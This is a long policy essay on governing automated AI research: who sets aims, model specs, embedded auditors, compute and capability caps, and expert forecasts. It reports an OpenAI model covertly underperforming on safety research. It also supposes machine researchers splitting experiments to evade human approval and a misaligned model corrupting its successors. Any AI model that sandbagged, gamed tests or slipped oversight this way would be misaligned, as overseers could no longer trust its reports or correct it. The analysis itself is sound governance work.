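Anthropic says that deciding which problems are worth working on is a job for its most senior staff. There is little evidence that models could do it. In one of the company's safety projects, agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's in-house institute, predicts that a system able to make a better version of itself on request, with no further help, will more likely than not exist by the end of 2028. A person would still make the request, but the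 system might have to decide what counted as better.

Choosing what the machines work on often means choosing between people's interests. A company that spends the next year making its models cheaper serves its customers, while one that spends it on safety also serves people who never buy anything from it. Machines could forecast the consequences of each option and might notice problems that people had neglected, but their forecasts would not determine whose interests should come first. If a company let the machines decide that anyway, it would be hard to hold anyone to account for the choice.

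Executives also divide the compute, and they can change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team, which OpenAI had since disbanded, never received anything close to that share.

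Machines might divide compute well, since they could compare thousands of proposals and reassign chips every hour. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed. But Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about the merits of safety proposals only a little more often than chance. Neither result comes from dividing a real budget among competing projects, where a mistake could waste months of compute.

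Whoever divides the compute can also shape the aims. Suppose executives tell an automated lab to make its model both cheaper and safer. The lab could use 95 percent of its chips to cut costs and 5 percent to improve safety, or split them evenly, and either division would follow the instruction. If the executives let the machines choose the division, they would also hand over much of the decision about aims.

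The evidence is strongest for experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each of eight research tasks. For a lab short of chips, such a gain would be about as useful as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments.

People would come to understand the research less. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of it, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People in that position would also struggle to set sensible aims, because they would not know what the research could achieve.

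A lab could delegate most experiments to machines and still have people approve the largest. Suppose it has 600,000 research chips and requires approval for any experiment that uses at least 1 percent of them for a week or more. No more than 100 of these can run at once, so people would approve at most about 100 a week. If each approval took a day, a project made up of week-long experiments would take about 14 percent longer. With the same wait, a project made up of hour-long experiments would take 25 times as long, so it makes sense to leave small experiments to the machines. However, the machines could avoid approval by splitting a large experiment into many small ones.

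### How much discretion the published rules allow

OpenAI's position is that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating the work or acting indirectly. The company added a note about this in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec creates a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. In an automated lab, the user would presumably be whoever assigned the project. If that were another machine, the rule would mean little unless the chain led back to a person.

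Models have some discretion within the chain. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to exercise judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz quotes a limit on this discretion, which is that a model may point out consequences a person has overlooked but should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI.

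Suppose a manager asks a machine researcher to compare ten ways of training a model, and after trying three it concludes that all ten are dead ends. Under the Spec, it should report this and could suggest something better. It should not quietly use the remaining chips for its own idea, even if it is sure the manager would agree. It should also say when it disagrees with a decision, keep its actions easy to follow, and support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

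So a machine researcher could choose experiments, and divide compute if given that job, but it could not adopt aims of its own, even good ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the revision, states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable argument for letting customers make their own choices, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's own research, where the company writes the rules, gives the orders and benefits from the results.

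The revision also moved the rule on controlling and reporting side effects to a level where users can override it. Side effects matter in research because one team's experiment might slow down everyone else's or damage a shared system. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, it would make no practical difference. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Research involves many hard cases because nobody knows beforehand whether an unusual step is a clever shortcut or a mistake.

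Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models is more restrictive. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control. According to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026), models would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any violation of the code as a failure. A machine that broke a rule to find a much cheaper way to train models would therefore have failed at its task. The requirement to stay understandable could slow research if machines would otherwise have developed more efficient ways to share results. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

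These documents describe what developers want from their models, but training may not produce it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Who could direct the research

Executives know the research best and can redirect it within hours. They also own shares, compete with rivals and answer to investors, so they have reasons to neglect work that mainly benefits outsiders. Full automation would make them more powerful, because they could redirect every machine researcher with one instruction, without having to persuade a team to take on a dull or controversial project.

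A board of directors can dismiss an executive, but usually depends on executives for its information. That problem would get worse if a lab finished several rounds of research between board meetings. Shareholders have even less influence over research. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority of votes, which protects them from outside investors. This helps if they want to fund safety research, but does harm if their judgement is poor.

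Governments can consider the interests of people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and voters can replace their governments. But governments know little about what happens inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what to report. They want companies to report, among other things, where AI systems are used in important research decisions. A government that received such reports could at least find out who was directing the research before deciding whether to intervene.

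Machines could also set the aims themselves. They would have no shares to protect and could consult far more people than a board does. But a model that decided how to train its successor would influence every later decision, since the successor would train the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the models that follow it. A mistake might pass from model to model without anyone noticing it, which would make it harder to reverse than one that new executives inherit from their predecessors.

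If AI stopped at human level, there would be less reason to take that risk. A superintelligent system might choose aims much better than any person could, but a human-level one would choose no better than a board, only faster and at lower cost. That would save little, because setting aims takes a tiny part of a lab's working time.

If a model had interests of its own, that would be a reason to protect it from harm, but not obviously a reason to let it choose what everyone else's chips are used for. Some people might argue that such interests would entitle it to a say. In its draft, Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood and rights for models. Reuters notes that Anthropic, in its equivalent document, calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status.

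### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside overseers don't direct any of the research, but a few can now observe it from inside Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's November assessment, so the usefulness of the new reports will depend largely on how narrow the redactions turn out to be.

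Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about their access than about their power, because American regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice that their examiners find, while METR can only report what it has found.

OpenAI has agreed to similar arrangements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor who came to test one model's honesty might never learn how much compute the company gave to safety research.

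Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

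The accord's auditors could be weaker or stronger than METR's staff at Anthropic, depending on what the companies show them and let them publish. One risk, familiar from financial auditing, is that a firm hired by the company it examines can lose the business if it finds too much. Publishing a few standard figures, such as the share of research compute that goes to safety, would be a modest improvement. These figures would reveal few secrets and would show whether a company had kept a promise like the one OpenAI made in 2023.

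### When nobody has to agree

People who want to misuse power normally need many others to cooperate. Chan and colleagues worry that automating important functions of a state could reduce how much human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power. A leader who wants to rig an election, for example, needs officials to falsify the count and police to suppress the protests, and some of them may refuse orders that machines doing those jobs might obey.

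The same argument applies to companies, because their researchers can refuse too. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

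Employees had this influence because the companies could not do the work without them. In a fully automated lab, a threat to quit would have little effect. But employees do not always act as a check on executives. At OpenAI, they used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise the chief executive. Without employees, the board would have won, though it might also have found it harder to learn what was happening in the company.

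Automation may weaken this check well before the last researcher leaves. An employee quoted by Anthropic recalls that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, each of which created "a little mutual awareness". Now they ask Claude. Staff who know less about each other's work are less likely to notice that something is wrong, or to trust each other enough to object together.

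Other concerns about power depend more on superintelligence. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. At a plateau, nobody would have machines much more intelligent than everyone else's. But a company with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals could still run a hundred times as many copies of its machines, and people in power would no longer need other people's cooperation once machines could do the jobs.

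The rules that keep machines from choosing their own aims make this problem harder, because a perfectly obedient researcher is safe only if the people who command it are trustworthy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI systems to follow the law, which would replace some of the protection that human refusal now provides. Such a rule would not have stopped Project Maven, because the contract was legal. Models could have a duty to report serious disagreements to the board or an outside auditor as well as to the person giving the orders. This would give the models no power over the research, but executives would find it harder to keep a controversial project secret.

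### Public steering and its dangers

Governments could also influence which research the companies choose. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue for this in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026). Innovators choose projects for profit and have little reason to care who gains and who loses. A government could compensate the losers afterwards, but doing so through taxes and benefits is costly and incomplete, so it may be better to encourage technologies that raise the demand for workers.

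An invented example shows why the cost of compensation matters:

| | Gain to owners | Gain to workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A replaces workers | $15 billion | −$5 billion | $10 billion |
| Project B assists workers | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |

A profit-seeking company chooses A. To make workers as well off as under B, the government would have to give them $9 billion. If it could transfer that money from owners at no extra cost, owners would keep $6 billion, and A would be better for them and no worse for workers. If every dollar that reached workers cost owners $1.50, owners would pay $13.5 billion and keep only $1.5 billion. They would then be better off under B, and workers would be no worse off. The two projects are equally good when a dollar of compensation costs owners about $1.22.

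Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technological progress becomes more valuable as technology begins to reduce the value of labour. Beyond a certain point it becomes less valuable, and redistributing income is better. Human-level AI might well be past that point, because choosing different research projects would not protect the wages of accountants or programmers for long. That choice might still help people who do physical work, until robots can do their work too.

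The case for steering AI research itself therefore needs a basis other than wages. Chan and colleagues, who include Korinek, suggest safety research and treatments for neglected diseases, which companies would have too little reason to fund even at a plateau. The tools they list include prizes, purchase commitments, tax incentives and compute grants. Compute grants are the most direct, because a government that supplies the chips can specify which project they are for.

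Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. The government could do this without naming the company, by writing a safety standard that described the company's existing methods in detail. That company would comply on the first day, while its rivals might spend a year rebuilding their systems. In return, the favoured company could offer the government political support or early access to its models.

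The objection is strongest against powers that let officials decide case by case who may proceed. A rule that applies to every lab above a published level of capability leaves less room for favouritism, especially if companies can challenge decisions in court. Reporting requirements leave even less, because they don't stop anyone's research. Prizes are also fairly safe from favouritism if anyone can enter and the test is public.

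If governments left the companies alone, the choice would still be political. Executives would choose the aims, and the larger their share of the world's chips, the more they would determine what research anyone did. A government that wanted to limit this without directing the research could reserve some public compute for universities and small companies and let them choose their own projects. At a plateau, these groups would have machines as capable as anyone's but would lack chips.

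## Could governments or companies stop the research at human level?

Governments and companies could slow AI research considerably, but no limit now in force would hold AI at human level. Chalmers counted such restraint among his "motivational defeaters". Restraint could take four forms: a cap on the compute used to train a model, a cap on what models can do, a limit on using AI for AI research, or a ban on the research itself. Most current proposals would delay progress by months or years and leave much of the research legal.

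### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute would limit how many operations developers could use to train a model. They could still run existing models for customers, train smaller ones and look for better algorithms. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 37,000 H100 chips for 90 days, so inspectors could look for it in chip sales, electricity use and data centre records.

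Better algorithms would weaken the cap every year. Suppose a government sets it at 10²⁶ operations and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, which is roughly the current rate that Chan and colleagues assume. After two years, the largest legal run would match a run with today's methods of

10²⁶ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, this 36-fold gain adds about 23 points. If developers could also quadruple their training compute each year, they would gain another 18 points, so the cap would remove less than half of the progress.

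If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the capped run would match a run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations after two years. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate cited earlier for small training runs, it would match a run of only 2.25 × 10²⁶. Some algorithms help mainly large models, so a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but it wouldn't stop it.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, the government would have to lower the cap from 10²⁶ operations to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years to hold capability still. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $160 million today. Training an equally capable model would cost $4.4 million after two years and about $120,000 after four, even if chips got no cheaper. Far more people could then afford to break the rule, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. A cap of 10²⁶ might also be too high from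 the start, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

### A cap on capability

A cap on capability would forbid models above a certain level of ability, however little compute they took to train. Developers could still make AI cheaper and safer, and build robots and specialised models. Auditors would test models, including unreleased ones, to check for breaches.

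A rule that stops research at human level needs a measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

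In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token, for a loss of 2.08. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second seems much closer to the limit because its loss per token is lower. Measuring loss per letter would solve this.

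Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it would give real text containing that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

A more serious weakness, which Kaplan also notes, is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, where reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that more of this training could turn existing models into AI that fully automates research. That AI could probably build smarter systems without breaching the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

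Tests of finished models would reflect the later training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. But a model might deliberately underperform on them, as one of OpenAI's models did on safety research.

Even a perfectly enforced cap on the capability of individual models might not prevent superintelligence, because millions of permitted copies working together could be superintelligent as a group. To rule this out, a government would also have to limit how many copies could work on the same problem.

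### A limit on using AI for AI research

Governments could restrict the use of the newest models in AI research without restricting the models themselves. People could then continue all kinds of AI research with weaker tools, and customers could use the newest models for everything else.

The mildest version is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

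Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. If the best models gained 16 index points a year, as in the earlier example, researchers would have to work with models 12 points below the best. This would slow the feedback loop while models were improving quickly. But it could not hold AI at human level, because developers could legally use the first model able to automate all AI research once its nine months were over. If progress then stalled, the rule would hardly matter, because old models would be as good as new ones. A permanent ceiling on the capability of models that researchers may use would be a stronger limit.

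An auditor could check which model wrote each piece of code and started each experiment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish the share of research that AI performs, which might also help outsiders notice a breach. But a company could move forbidden work to chips that nobody monitored. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing almost any such rule requires audited records of all the company's compute.

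SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of compute used for AI research. Both rules would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) supports the bill but identifies a large loophole. The bill exempts models trained with no more than 10²⁵ operations, and a new model of that size can probably already beat the larger, several-month-old models that the waiting period would allow. Developers could therefore avoid the wait by doing research with small new models.

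### A ban on the research itself

A complete ban would forbid any work to make AI more capable, including experiments on small models. Companies could still sell and use the AI they already had. Safety research could continue if officials could distinguish it from the banned work, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable.

Governments could instead limit the compute used for the research. In an example from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capability research from 64 to 19 percent. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for safety and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Larsen and Dean count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research, to avoid arguments about mixed projects.

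The company would record what every chip was doing. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 percent of compute, even if the company tried to cheat.

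An error of 6 percent is small for a rule meant to slow research, but large for a ban. If a company had 1.1 million H100s, the number Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, 6 percent would be 66,000 chips. Those chips could complete a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

Small secret projects would be even harder to find. If one chip can run about ten AI workers, as Todd estimated, 1,000 chips could run 10,000 AI researchers using only about as much electricity as a large office building. With few chips left for experiments, the researchers might make slow progress, but they could keep working for years. People can also develop ideas without chips. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, and signs such as experts who suddenly stopped publishing.

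### Proposals for a halt or a slowdown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signers. The ban would allow human-level AI, but the statement doesn't specify where research would have to stop. No government has enacted such a ban.

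The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep the restrictions, potentially for decades, until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. The treaty comes closest to a plan for staying at human level. The drafters concede that it would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets during inspections, but think racing to superintelligence would be worse. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon and suggest introducing it in stages.

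Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, would allow superintelligence eventually. The group's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay it from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* sets out the main steps:

- The two countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop new training runs everywhere.
- After long negotiations, training resumes. Frontier developers must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the model weights private, so that secret projects can't copy them.
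- China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country can threaten the other's chips, and each would rather destroy its own than lose them to its rival.

The group prefers this to a lasting halt because treaties eventually fail and secret projects become more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. It thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that careful work with more capable models would help safety research. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

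In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that "pacing" is popular because AI is moving very fast, but will be hard to achieve while nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

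In his November plan, Amodei proposes laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wants waiting periods and government power to block dangerous training. He argues that everything is now happening faster and that developers need time to build AI safely. But he opposes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan would slow the approach to superintelligence without ruling it out.

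*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models | New bill |
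| SAFE AI Act | Limits on the growth of capabilities or research inputs | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on AI research. The government's AI testing centre could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. People could still do the research with AI's help, so it would continue, but more slowly. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

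None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again in the next one. Public opinion may help, since a poll for Hashim's publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

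International limits are even further away. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, but a hotline does not restrict research.

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Anthropic has already slowed down a little by choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capability research.

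The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such measures would delay AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
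| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The first three rows give medians from Lifland, who thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The last row gives a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean for a cap that starts in January 2027. All three forecasters favour a slowdown. The figures for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

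The training delay has so little effect partly because researchers can use the time to improve the algorithms for the big run. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements could be right, since one company can lose much of its lead through a delay that has almost no effect on when the world gets more capable AI.

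These delays are far too short to keep AI at human level for decades. Anthropic's example is mainly evidence that a leading company will accept some loss of competitiveness for safety. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but rivals could continue.

### The case against restraint

A lasting halt would give up whatever benefits only superintelligence could bring. Amodei stresses medicine and the reduction of poverty. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Nobody knows well what share of deaths superintelligence would prevent or how much a delay would reduce the risk of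 extinction, so people who disagree about the danger reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation.

The loss would be smaller if the halt came at human level, because billions of human-level machines could still work on medicine and other sciences. Under Plan A, the economy would roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That forecast is speculative, but it shows how much growth the plan's supporters think is possible during a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers".

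A slowdown may also be an inefficient way to improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can take compute for safety research from either customers or capability research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts it to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slows capability research. The model supports protecting safety research whatever else governments do, but it compares only ways to complete the transition to advanced AI and does not test a lasting halt at human level. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is also unlikely to reassure people who want such a halt.

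The strongest objection to a halt is probably that rivals would continue. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States halted alone for a year and China kept its pace, China would probably catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in America would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. This would help for a while but would not stop a country determined to do its own research.

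Lifland wants the United States to halt research first and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Halting first might convince China that the United States was serious, or it might remove China's reason to make concessions. Better verification would reduce that risk, since each side could agree to stop for only as long as it could see that the other had stopped too.

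A successful halt might still end badly. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position. If governments capped only capability, developers could keep finding better algorithms without using them. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years they would have a 36-fold gain to use at once when the cap was lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, but argue that it does harm only if the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the cap gradually or restricting work on algorithms during the halt.

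Large companies might turn the rules to their own advantage. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its "safety first" approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and served the company's business interests. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) warns that if companies have to argue that each model is safe, auditors may approve dangerous models, because nobody knows what a convincing argument would look like.

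Simple limits are less likely to protect the leading companies from competition. SB 27's research limits apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so small companies would avoid the cost. A cap on capability would help competitors catch up, because the leaders could not move ahead. A ban on research would instead preserve the lead of the companies that had the best models when it started, for as long as it lasted.

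Numerical limits can also be weaker than they sound. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators could eventually cap each company's contribution to the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, for example at less than 1 percent a month. A company that stayed just under this limit could create a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). A government that intended to keep AI at human level for decades would need a limit hundreds of times stricter.

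## What do forecasters and AI researchers expect?

In the largest survey, from 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. Smaller groups of experts disagree about whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off. Most of these answers predate the AI systems of 2026, and almost all are about progress. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters whether people would keep paying for the research.

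### Two years or thirty?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The survey's term for human-level AI is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

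Some respondents then answered a question about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the exact wording. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, how likely is "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty? A separate group gave the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. Each question had almost 300 respondents in 2023, and the medians have barely changed since 2016:

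| Median chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Respondents' estimates varied widely around the medians. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 percent for the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and from 5 to 50 percent for the chance of faster technological progress in the same period.

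A third group in 2023 judged the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 respondents, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

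The median researcher gave superintelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving within thirty years, which leaves a 40 percent chance of a plateau lasting at least that long. Respondents were more confident that technological progress would speed up greatly within thirty years than that superintelligence would arrive. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many could imagine human-level machines transforming research in every field without becoming superintelligent.

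The question's wording makes the 60 percent hard to interpret. Machines count as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a human-level system that cost a hundredth as much as a person would qualify. The chance of superintelligence as defined here should therefore be lower than 60 percent. The starting point is also stricter than human-level AI, because machines have to beat people at every task, not just match them. The time from human-level AI to vastly better machines would therefore be longer than the period in the question.

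The superintelligence question may also have drawn lower answers because it asked only for the probability for a fixed year. People expect AI milestones later when asked this way than when they give a year for a fixed probability. For high-level machine intelligence, they put an even chance 34 years away when given fixed years and 17 years away when given fixed probabilities.

The surveys also contain larger inconsistencies. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would be able to do every job only by 2116. In 2016, the researchers expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in about 45 years. Yet their median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

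### What has happened since

The 2023 respondents had used GPT-4 but not agents that could do hours of research without help. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30 percent. By 2026, AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

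More recent forecasts of AI's programming ability have also been too low. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

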